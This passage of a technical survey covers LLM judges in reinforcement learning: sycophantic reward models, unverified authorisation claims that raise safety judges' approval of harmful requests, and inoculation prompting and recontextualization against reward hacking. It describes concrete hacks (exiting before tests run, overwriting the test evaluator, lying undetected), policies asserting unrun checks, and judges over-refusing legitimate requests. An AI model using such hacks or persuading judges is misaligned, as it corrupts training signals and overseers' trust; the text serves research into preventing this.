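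The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on this data and, separately, on IFTrain. With IFTrain's reward, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. For example, the policy received full marks for answering "China" to a prompt that asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times.

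With LIFT-Train, the median response length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of the high-scoring responses had fewer than 30 words. Some of that difference comes from the tasks, since a request for a document calls for a longer answer. But responses also didn't degenerate after training on a version without outlines, which is closer to IFTrain's format. The topics still differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the content requirements either.

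The table shows scores at step 180. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are outside benchmarks that neither training set imitates.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train prevented the collapse, but it hardly improved scores except on the benchmark built the same way. Its gains on the two outside benchmarks were under 1 point, and it lost nearly all of IFTrain's improvement on IFBench.

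Goldstein and colleagues write that a response earns almost nothing if it meets every formatting constraint without being a meaningful document. Their formula doesn't support this, because the 90% of the reward based on constraints covers those checked by programs as well as those checked by the judge. If a task had equal numbers of each, a response could pass every program's check, fail every content requirement the judge checks, and still earn about 0.45, before any credit for the outline. The policy can earn much more by writing the document, which may be enough to prevent the collapse.

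Checking the content requirements also depends on the judge's accuracy. On 305 human-labelled examples, the judge accepted 221 of the 227 sections that met their requirement, but also 45 of the 78 that did not. It did worse when given the whole document and the full prompt instead of one section and one requirement, wrongly accepting 68 of the 78.

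## How visible context can mislead a judge or be exploited

Goldstein and colleagues found that their judge accepted more bad sections when it read the whole document and the full prompt than when it read one section and one requirement. Wrong documents and reference summaries also misled judges in earlier experiments. Extra text gives a judge more to misread, and some of it may come from a user who wants a particular verdict or from the policy that will be trained on the score.

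The best argument for withholding context comes from medicine. In clinical trials, the people who assess patients often aren't told which treatment each patient received, because their expectations could affect what they record. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* applies the same reasoning to LLM judges. If a judge rates an answer differently after reading the discussion that led to it, the rating no longer measures only the answer.

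The analogy works for only some context. An assessor can interpret a patient's blood pressure without knowing which pill the patient took, but a judge can't tell whether a 140-word answer is acceptable without knowing the word limit. Developers should therefore show the judge any text that affects what a response deserves and hide the rest. This is difficult when one message contains both kinds, as in "My pharmacist says ibuprofen kills germs. What is it for? Keep it under 60 words."

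### When misleading text affects training

Text that misleads a judge doesn't change what the policy learns if it raises the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount. It then acts like the offsets described earlier.

Visible context changes training when it raises the scores of some responses more than others. At β = 0.1, an undeserved bonus of 0.2 for a habit would raise its frequency from 10% of responses to 45%.

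Several kinds of text in the visible context can mislead a judge or be exploited. The user may state an opinion that some responses repeat, or claim a role or permission that seems to justify only some responses. The conversation may also contain words addressed to the judge or text that the policy wrote earlier.

### Opinions in the request

Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how reward models learn to give higher scores to responses that mirror the user's view. A policy can raise its score with phrases such as "you're right that" or, less visibly, by leaving out evidence against that view.

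Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They kept only the questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view. They then added a suggested answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to the user's message.

| Reward model | Backed the user's wrong answer | Backed the user's right answer |
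|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

Since every model had already answered these questions correctly, the first column should be 0% and the second 100%. DeBERTa, the oldest model, did badly even when the user was right, so some of its errors probably come from the changed prompt rather than deference. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of deference because it almost always backed a correct suggestion but also backed a wrong one more than half the time.

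This problem also affects judges that see only the request, because users usually put their opinions there. Hiding the system prompt from the judge therefore does not protect against it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a judge's taste for agreement changes the policy. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, and m₀ the same average over the rest. In the notation used here, the share that agrees after training is

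p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Comparing average scores can give the wrong prediction. Suppose that before training, 10% of responses agree with the user, and every response that corrects the user scores 0.3. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and 10% are so well written that they score 1. The average score is then 0.3 for correcting responses and 0.1 for agreeing ones. At β = 1, training lowers the share that agrees to 9%. At β = 0.1, it raises the share to 92%, because a weak KL penalty lets the policy concentrate on the few agreeing responses that score 1.

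Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models favor agreement with the user. They took questions with known answers, added a mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of N ordinary responses. On the prompts where it favored agreement, the chosen responses agreed with the user more often as N grew, and on the other prompts they agreed less often. Stronger selection therefore made the answers more truthful on most of these prompts. This is a reason not to assume that every judge shown a user's opinion will reward flattery.

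Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share any mistake in the prompt. Lambert traced the same concern to John Schulman.

### Removing the opinion and keeping the constraint

A developer can remove misleading claims from the judge's copy of the message. In the ibuprofen example, the judge would receive "What is ibuprofen for? Keep it under 60 words." It could still check the length, but it wouldn't see the pharmacist's claim and so couldn't reward a response for matching it.

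Removing the opinion can make a good answer look worse, because good answers often respond to it. Twelve words explaining that ibuprofen doesn't kill germs look like a digression to a judge that never saw the claim. For some requests, such as "Is my pharmacist right?", the task is to assess the opinion, so removing it leaves nothing to judge. A language model would probably do the editing, and it could delete a real constraint along with the opinion.

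Another approach is to vary the user's opinion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that sycophancy tests include counterfactual user positions and measure agreement separately from correctness. A developer could apply the same idea to rewards by scoring each response twice, once with the user's opinion and once with the opposite opinion, and averaging the scores. If the judge gives the same bonus for agreement in both directions, averaging cancels the bonus in comparisons between responses that take opposite sides. This doubles the number of judgments, and it fails for responses that mention what the user said, because they no longer fit the altered message.

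Another option is to keep the opinion and tell the judge whether it is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, an evaluation that labels each user claim by its validity, its stakes and how open the question is. The grader can then distinguish deserved agreement from agreement with a mistake. But somebody has to produce those labels, and if one is wrong, the judge would reward the policy for repeating the error.

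Correcting the score afterwards can cause other problems. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in each reward model's activations that represented agreement with the user, and removed it. They could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. The same technique worked much better for length.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is β·ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that number is negative. In the example above, it is 0.47 at β = 0.1. To apply it, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and have a program that detects agreement. The program will sometimes confuse neutral wording with endorsement, and the policy can learn to exploit these errors. Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty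 but did not train a policy with it.

### Claims about who is asking

Sometimes the right answer does depend on the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of such cases. An order for a few bottles of beer is routine for most adults but harmful for someone who is pregnant or has an alcohol use disorder. The benchmark has 157 user profiles and 1,507 instructions that a model should refuse because of the attached profile. It also has 429 benign cases, which the researchers made by replacing the profile with an unremarkable one, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. On average, 18 models refused only 18.6% of the harmful instructions and fulfilled 81.6% of the benign ones.

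A judge therefore needs the user's profile to score these responses. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much the profile matters. They collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had OpenAI's o3 rate its safety with and without the profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote the profiles.

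The advice scored about 5 out of 7 when the judge, o3, saw no description of the user. When o3 could see who the user was, the same advice scored about 3 for highly vulnerable users, while the score for users with low vulnerability stayed about the same or rose by up to a point. When the prompt also included up to five facts about the user, so that the models could adapt their advice, the score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size.

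Both studies treat the profile as true. In a real conversation, it may be something the user typed. Suppose a judge scores a refusal 0.5 higher than an answer to a dangerous request, but scores the answer 0.5 higher if the user claims to be authorised. The policy reads the claim as well, so training teaches it to answer whenever the claim appears. That is the right lesson if the claims are true. If anyone can make them, the policy has learned to drop a safeguard on request. (Developers sometimes grant a permission deliberately during training, but they know that it is genuine.)

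Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested how unsupported claims affect nine open-weight models acting as safety checks. Adding a claim of authorisation raised their average approval of harmful requests from 15.6% to 29.8%. These models approved or refused requests rather than scoring a policy's responses, but a reward judge could make the same mistake. Telling the models to reject unverified claims did not reliably solve the problem, since some still accepted them and others began to refuse legitimate requests.

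### Putting conditions in a separate field

Hu recommends attaching a claim's verification status to it as structured data instead of leaving it in the running text. For a reward judge, this could mean a field that only the developer's software can fill. If a hospital's login system has confirmed that the user is a nurse, the field records this. The judge still receives the user's message, with an instruction to treat claims in it about identity or permission as unverified.

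The judge can accept preferences about length, tone and format, such as a word limit, directly from the message without verification, because users are entitled to a short answer whoever they are. Verification matters when a claimed fact would change which answers are safe.

The risk of believing an unverified claim also depends on whether it calls for more caution or less. A user's claim to be pregnant gives the policy a reason to be more careful, and believing it when it is false usually leads to little worse than an overcautious answer, whereas believing a false claim of professional authority can cause real harm. A developer could therefore let unverified claims make the judge stricter but never more lenient.

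This rule would disadvantage honest users who can't prove what they say. A nurse using a public chatbot, for example, would get the same answer as anyone else. The developer also has to build the verification system and keep the policy from writing to the field. The judge then has to use the field, and the rigidity that Alloula and colleagues found in safety judges could lead one to refuse a nurse whose role the hospital had confirmed.

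### Text for the judge and text from the policy

Users and the owners of web pages that the policy retrieves can write text intended to influence a judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* cites work by Hwang and colleagues in which persuasive text, including reports of majority opinion, raised judges' scores for incorrect mathematical solutions.

In training, the text's effect depends largely on where it appears. If it is in the prompt, every response to that prompt shares it, so it may do little more than shift all the scores together. But if only some responses contain it and it raises their scores, the policy is directly rewarded for writing more of it. This is how the policy in *AdvancedIF* learned to assert that it had followed all the instructions. Hiding the conversation from the judge doesn't prevent this, because the judge still reads the response.

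Text that the policy wrote in earlier turns or in its notes can mislead the judge or be exploited. If training starts every attempt from the same saved conversation, the earlier turns are identical and the judge compares only what follows. But if each attempt covers a whole task from the beginning, the notes differ too. An attempt whose notes report a successful check may then score higher even if the policy never ran the check, and training on that score makes such notes more likely. The log with hidden errors in Lang and colleagues' example works the same way.

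This can happen without any strategy by the policy. Hu found that ordinary summaries sometimes keep a claim but drop the warning that it is unverified.

### Writing the checklist first

One defence is to set the criteria for a good response before anyone reads it. A model turns the request and the developer's conditions into specific questions, such as whether the answer has fewer than 60 words and whether it avoids brand names. A second judge receives only these questions and the response. Weng and colleagues used a version of this, with criteria that GPT-5 wrote before training began.

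The benchmark by In and colleagues records whether a model should refuse each instruction for a given user, so the LLM judge only has to decide whether the response refused or complied. It can do this without knowing anything about the user. On 100 sampled cases, a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, matched human annotators 92% of the time.

A response can't change a checklist that already exists, and the second judge never sees persuasive text from earlier in the conversation. That judge still reads the response, so a claim of success in it could influence the verdict. A narrow question leaves less room for this than a request for an overall score. For claims about what the policy did, such as running a test, the judge should use a record that the policy can't edit.

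The checklist has drawbacks too. The model that writes it reads the original conversation and could itself be misled, although the developer can inspect the checklist before training. A list fixed at the start may not suit the fifth turn of a conversation. It will also miss faults that nobody expected, and a policy can learn to satisfy the list without giving better answers. The version by In and colleagues is particularly crude because it cannot reward a response that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest.

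### Labels that change verdicts without a mention

Context can also affect a judge when nobody is trying to influence it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges pairs of texts with invented labels, such as a date of 1950 for one text and 2025 for the other. They then swapped the labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short pieces of creative writing, and asked for a brief reason with every verdict.

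The table shows the results for creative writing. The first three numeric columns give a label's net effect, which is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when that text had the label than when the other text did. The last column gives the rate at which the judge's reasons mentioned the label, for whichever of the three kinds of label had the highest rate.

| Judge | "2025", not "1950" | "Human", not "language model" | "Educated", not "uneducated" | Label mentioned |
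|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. A recent date or an expert author might be reasonable evidence that a factual explanation is accurate, but preferring a story because its author went to university is much harder to justify. All six judges are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be less affected by such labels.

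The judges' stated reasons did not reliably show what had affected their verdicts. The dates moved Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 71 points but never appeared in its reasons. On the factual explanations, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons, but that label moved its verdicts by only 3 points. A developer therefore can't tell from a judge's reasons whether context has misled it.

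### Scoring with and without the context

A more reliable check is to score the same response with and without the context and compare the scores. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* did this with answers to 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Four open-weight models answered each question, then answered again after reading the views of six named people. The six people either all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split. Judges rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once with the discussion visible and once without it.

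The number γ summarises each judge's reaction to the discussion. When all six people were right, showing the discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by e^γ, and when all six were wrong, it divided the odds by the same amount. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, γ was +0.64 for Mistral 7B, which multiplies the odds by 1.9. Four other judges had negative values, from −0.10 for GPT-4o to −0.33 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen2.5 7B hardly reacted on TruthfulQA but had a positive γ on the other two benchmarks. Averaging the judges would have hidden much of this variation. Because γ doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the discussion, it doesn't show whether judges were adopting the group's view or reacting against it.

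Hiding the discussion did not make the judges accurate. Without it, they rated the benchmarks' right answers 3.91 on average and the wrong answers 2.32. Giving them the correct answer to compare against widened the gap, with averages of 4.90 and 1.60. For questions with one right answer, giving a judge that answer may help more than hiding distracting context.

The paper suggests that judges could rate an answer blind first and then report whether the context changes the rating. The change needs careful interpretation, as these invented scores for the pharmacist example show:

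| Answer | Without the context | With the context | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 50 words | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Correct, 140 words | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Claims that ibuprofen kills germs, 50 words | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The context raises the first and third scores by 5 points each. The first answer deserves the increase because it met the word limit. The third deserves only part of it, because the judge also rewarded it for repeating the pharmacist's mistake. Always using the lower score would remove the third answer's undeserved points, but it would also rank the 140-word answer above the one that followed the instruction, which is the same error a judge makes when it can't see the context.

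To find the cause, the developer can remove one piece of context at a time. Suppose the judge sees the word limit but not the pharmacist's remark, and gives the first answer 9 and the third answer 3. The remark then accounts for 4 of the third answer's points and none of the first's. If an increase comes from text other than conditions the developer wrote or the user legitimately set, the developer should send the response to a person for review or withhold that text from the judge.

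A judge that makes good use of context still needs this test. Alloula and colleagues ranked judges by how often an explanation of unfamiliar terms changed their verdicts. The judges most affected by relevant explanations also tended to be the most affected by irrelevant ones, although the irrelevant ones did little damage to accuracy overall.

Testing each piece of context separately takes a lot of compute. A prompt with ten removable pieces needs eleven scores for every response, and the test still misses effects that appear only when two pieces occur together. A developer would probably run the test on a sample before training and repeat it during training, since a policy can start writing text that sways the judge's scores long after the first check.

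## Giving the judge and the policy different instructions

In the cases so far, the judge and the policy read different text because nobody changed a default, or because the developer wanted to keep misleading text away from the judge. Some training methods deliberately give the two different text to change what the policy learns.

Each training step uses three texts: the prompt the policy is given to generate a response, the text the judge is given to score it, and the prompt used in the update. The update makes the response more or less likely as a reply to that third text, which can differ from the original prompt because the software can swap prompts in between. The table shows methods that change at least one of the three texts, along with what the finished model is given in use.

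| Method | Generate | Score | Update | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment, fine-tuning | Request and safety specification | Request and specification | Request | Request |
| Deliberative alignment, reinforcement learning | Request | Request and specification | Request | Request |
| Inoculation prompting, fine-tuning | Nothing (the responses already exist) | Nothing | Request and an instruction to misbehave | Request |
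| Inoculation prompting, reinforcement learning | Request and an instruction or permission to misbehave | Usually test results | Same as for generating | Request |
| Recontextualization | Request and a warning against misbehaving | The original, flawed reward | Request and permission to misbehave | Request |
| Evaluation-conditioned training, reinforcement learning | Request and a description of the judge | A reward that fits the description | Same as for generating | Request and a description of a strict judge |

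### A safety policy that only the judge reads

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and its other early reasoning models to follow safety rules. Engineers put the relevant safety specification in the system prompt and had a model write its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that could read the specification filtered the results. The engineers then removed the system prompts from the remaining examples and fine-tuned the model on them, so it learned to recall the rules without having them in the prompt.

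In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the reward model still had the specification. The policy presumably didn't, since the aim was a model that could recall the rules from memory, though OpenAI doesn't say this outright. In one example, a user sent an encoded request for an untraceable way to pay for a porn site. The trained model decoded the message, recalled the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refused.

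The developers did not leave the specification in every prompt. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) gives two reasons against doing so: the extra text can slow responses down, and the model may still miss the rule that applies.

The judge also doesn't see the policy's written reasoning and scores only the answer against the specification. This is because, as BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* explains, rewarding or penalizing the reasoning could teach a model to conceal bad intentions while still acting on them.

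A hidden specification works here because the request largely determines which rules apply. If a request always comes with the same specification, the policy can in principle learn exactly what the judge rewards. For example, it could learn a hidden rule that every answer about ibuprofen must warn people with stomach ulcers. If the hidden principles varied at random, the policy could only learn to do well on average.

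The hidden rubrics of 2026 mostly have this form too. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write criteria for particular prompts before training, so a policy that met the same kind of prompt again could learn what the judge would look for, but it had to infer this from its scores. OpenAI sees the same problem in older methods that used written principles only to produce labels, because the model then has to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment avoids some of that guesswork by teaching the model the text of the rules before the judge starts scoring against them.

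### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting changes the policy's prompt instead. Suppose a set of coding examples contains solutions that pass the visible test by returning the expected value, without solving the problem. The developer leaves these solutions unchanged but adds to each prompt an instruction to cheat in this way. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model cheats less than if it had trained on the original prompts.

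Two teams described the method in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model later used Spanish about 60% of the time if it was trained without the instruction, but reliably used French if the instruction was included with only the Spanish half.

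The same team tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to show a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), which shares its main title with a different paper, tested inoculation prompts on cheating in code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic replies. In the coding test, every solution in the training data was a hack, but with two of the four inoculation prompts the model still wrote more correct solutions than before training, probably because it learned Python syntax and instruction-following from the same examples.

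Choosing the prompt is harder than these results suggest. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts tended to work better if they elicited the fault more strongly before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the prompts elicited any hacking before training, so the test couldn't rank them. Small changes in wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

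The prompt also has to describe the data. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked by a trigger in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code. Calling the model evil in every prompt did little, but prompts that described it as evil only when the message contained an unusual token worked well. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, simple prompts failed, and the only prompt that worked borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the dataset. A developer who knows the fault in that much detail might be able to filter the data instead.

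### How a prompt can explain a fault away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, offer a formula for why this works. They treat the reward as a combination of scores for separate traits, some of which the developer never meant to reward. Let c_u(x, y) measure how strongly a response shows an unwanted trait u, and let P_u be a prompt that requests it. The prompt explains the trait away if

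log π₀(y | x, P_u) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ · log c_u(x, y)

Here π₀ is the model before training, and λ is how strongly the trait contributes to the reward. The left side is how much the prompt changes a response's log-probability. If this matches the change that training would otherwise make for the trait, the model has nothing left to learn about the trait, and the update can go toward learning everything else in the data.

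Suppose a model hacks 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99), and half the solutions in its training data are hacks. Without inoculation, training has to multiply the odds by 99 to match the data. If an inoculation prompt raises the rate to 50%, the odds don't need to change, and the model should go back to 1% when the developer removes the prompt. A weaker prompt might raise the rate only to 10%. Training would then multiply the odds by 9, and if that change carried over fully, the model would hack about 8% of the time without the prompt. This fits the finding that prompts work better when they strongly elicit the fault.

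Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by planting traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the data for Llama 3.1 8B. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the planted traits, though the effect varied by trait. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, r′ = r − λ·s_u, also substantially reduced them. This method makes the same correction in the judge instead of the prompt.

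The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning. A fixed dataset contains the same share of hacks whatever the prompt, but a reward that favours hacks keeps making them more likely. At the KL-regularised optimum, a judge that scores hacks higher multiplies their odds by the same factor with or without an inoculation prompt, provided that the prompt doesn't affect the scores. The formula for that optimum therefore gives no reason on its own to expect inoculation to protect against hacking. Inoculation could still help if training has no KL penalty and stops changing the policy once every response earns full reward, because a policy that starts out hacking needs to change less to reach that point. It could also help if the policy learns to hack only when the prompt is there.

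### Should the judge see an inoculation prompt?

Inoculation puts an instruction in the policy's prompt that the developer doesn't want the finished model to follow in general. Suppose the prompt requests reward hacking and the policy writes two programs, one that solves the problem and one that calls a command that exits before the tests run and reports success. The table shows how different judges might score them.

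| Judge | Honest solution | Hack | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that only runs the tests | 1 | 1 | Whichever route passes more often |
| LLM judge that sees the request to hack | 0 | 1 | Hacking when told to |
| LLM judge that doesn't see it but spots the hack | 1 | 0 | Honest work, against the instruction |
| LLM judge that doesn't see it and misses the hack | 1 | 1 | Whichever route passes more often |

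As earlier sections recommended, the second judge scores the response against the policy's actual instructions. But the policy then earns nothing for solving problems, which was the purpose of the training. The third judge rewards solving problems, but it also rewards the policy for disobeying its system prompt. If this happens often, the policy might learn to ignore other system prompts too.

Wichers and colleagues have some evidence on that risk from fine-tuning. They added inoculation prompts to clean data, in which the responses didn't show the requested fault. Performance on the tasks did not fall significantly. Scores on IFEval were unchanged after training on code but fell after training on Reddit replies.

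Researchers have argued about the same point in online forums. One objected that training a model on good answers to prompts that request bad ones should make it less obedient to system prompts in general. One reply was that developers should avoid such mismatches by labelling, at least roughly, which examples contain the fault. Another suggestion was a conditional instruction telling the model to get the reward by any means, which will sometimes mean doing what the developer intended. An honest solution would then not disobey the prompt. However, fine-tuning experiments had found general instructions of this kind less effective than specific ones.

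One critic called inoculation an ad hoc trick that might fail in more capable models, because training would still build a strong habit of hacking. A defender replied that if training is going to reward hacking anyway, the instructions should match what is rewarded, because telling the policy not to hack and then rewarding hacks would teach it to disobey. This is a good argument when the developer knows roughly which hacks are available. The defender conceded that, without this knowledge, the only instruction sure to match is to do whatever scores highest, which gives little indication of how the model should behave in use.

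It is probably best to word the inoculation prompt as permission and leave it out of the judge's prompt. If the policy may hack but doesn't have to, an honest solution breaks no instruction, and a judge that prefers it doesn't teach disobedience. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes prompts that permit hacking ("hack okay") and prompts that request it ("please hack"). The judge should still see the word limits, house rules and other conditions that will apply in use. An inoculation prompt is different because the developer uses it to control what the policy generalises from training, not to change what counts as a good answer. Researchers have yet to test this arrangement properly, because in the coding tasks where they have tried inoculation, a program usually gives the reward instead of a judge.

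### Writing under one prompt and learning under another

Recontextualization generates responses under one prompt and trains the policy on them under another. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) generate responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and score them with the usual, flawed reward. They then replace the prompt with one that permits misbehaviour and update the policy as if it had given the responses to the new prompt.

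If the response is honest, the policy learns to stay honest even when it is allowed not to be. If the response is a hack that fooled the judge, the policy at least learns to hack only where the prompt allowed it. Training never rewards the policy for hacking when it was told not to.

A calculation shows how much the direction of the swap matters. Suppose the policy hacks 2% of the time when warned against hacking, 10% with a neutral prompt and 40% with permission. Suppose also that the update ignores the reward and only trains the policy to imitate the responses it receives.

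| Responses come from | Update uses | Change in the odds of hacking | Hacking with a neutral prompt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (2%) | Permission (40%) | Divided by about 33 | 0.3% |
| Permission (40%) | Warning (2%) | Multiplied by about 33 | 78% |

The last column assumes that the change carries over fully to the neutral prompt, which wouldn't happen so neatly in real training. But the researchers found the same asymmetry. When they encouraged misbehaviour during generation and removed the encouragement for the update, the model became a reward hacker even with a perfectly accurate reward.

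Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualization prevented models from learning four faults: overfitting to the evaluation criteria in chat, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that evaluates the code, and sycophancy. In an early experiment on deception, the reward model was trained with a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The reward model's training data gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so the best strategy was to lie without getting caught. Models trained with recontextualization deceived less and did better on the true objective than models trained normally.

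The method has drawbacks. With a stronger lie detector, ordinary training worked better, so swapping the prompts can do harm when the reward is already good. The researchers also later found that part of the benefit in this experiment came from a side effect of the training algorithm, which limited how much the policy could change. And the policy learns from responses to prompts it wasn't given, which could weaken its attention to instructions, as inoculation on clean data can.

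A judge used with this method should see either the prompt that produced the response or the plain request with its normal conditions. If it sees the permissive prompt, it may accept the shortcuts the method is meant to discourage.

### Partial protection in reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied inoculation prompts to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their policy still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer led to broader misalignment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

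Preventing the hack itself is harder. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built two flawed training environments. In one, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems but could define its own version of the function that ran the tests. *Steering RL Training*, a longer account of these coding experiments, reports that the model tried this in 0.09% of answers before training. It discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked 79% of the time.

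Inoculation gave modest protection that varied greatly between runs. In some runs, the model hacked little once the prompt was removed, while in others it learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced the model's ability to solve problems the most.

Changing the score worked better. When a penalty cancelled the reward for hacks flagged by a perfectly accurate monitor, hacking stayed near 0%, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Hacking also stayed at 0% with a monitor that used the model's internal activations and was right only 80% of the time. So if a judge can detect a fault, a developer should probably penalize it before trying inoculation. The case for inoculation is strongest for faults the judge misses, although a developer still needs some idea of what those faults are to write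 the prompt.

Two other studies found different results for how well inoculation works. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained on coding tasks with inoculation still hacked between 23% and 45% of the time, depending on the system prompt used for testing. Without any countermeasure, the rate was 49.8% under the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it.

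How clearly the prompt reveals the loophole may explain part of the difference. The prompt in *Countdown-Code* revealed it, as did the best prompt in Wong's experiments. A policy whose prompt reveals the loophole can use it from the start, whereas a policy that discovers it during training has to learn the hack, and that learning can carry over to other prompts.

In fine-tuning, the inoculation prompt can't change the responses, because they already exist. But in reinforcement learning, the policy writes its responses under the prompt, so requesting hacks produces more of them for the judge to reward. Kohonen, in *Vili Kohonen's Shortform*, argues that inoculation is suited to keeping a narrow fault from spreading, and that developers should not use it to prevent reward hacking. For large training runs, Kohonen prefers recontextualization, which discourages hacks while the policy is writing.

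### When an unrelated prompt has the same effect

Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from changing the prompt between training and testing. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model can learn to show everything it was taught only after that sentence. Riché and Warncke (2026) attribute part of inoculation's effect to this, which is called conditionalization.

Their experiments covered seven fine-tuning set-ups. In several, an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about the planet Venus, suppressed some of the traits the model had learned. In one set-up, the data taught the model to answer both in French and playfully, and the researchers wanted to keep only the French. A fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. Wording the request in thousands of different ways brought back most of the French, with only a little more playfulness. But in most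 of the other set-ups, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

This can't account for the whole effect. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions in their coding experiment, and these did much worse than instructions to hack. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt worded almost like a successful one, but without mentioning the fault, did not prevent emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke couldn't say how much of the benefit was due to conditionalization, and the amount seemed to vary a lot between set-ups. A fair test of inoculation should therefore include a model trained with an irrelevant prompt, and check whether the wanted behaviour survives and the unwanted one disappears.

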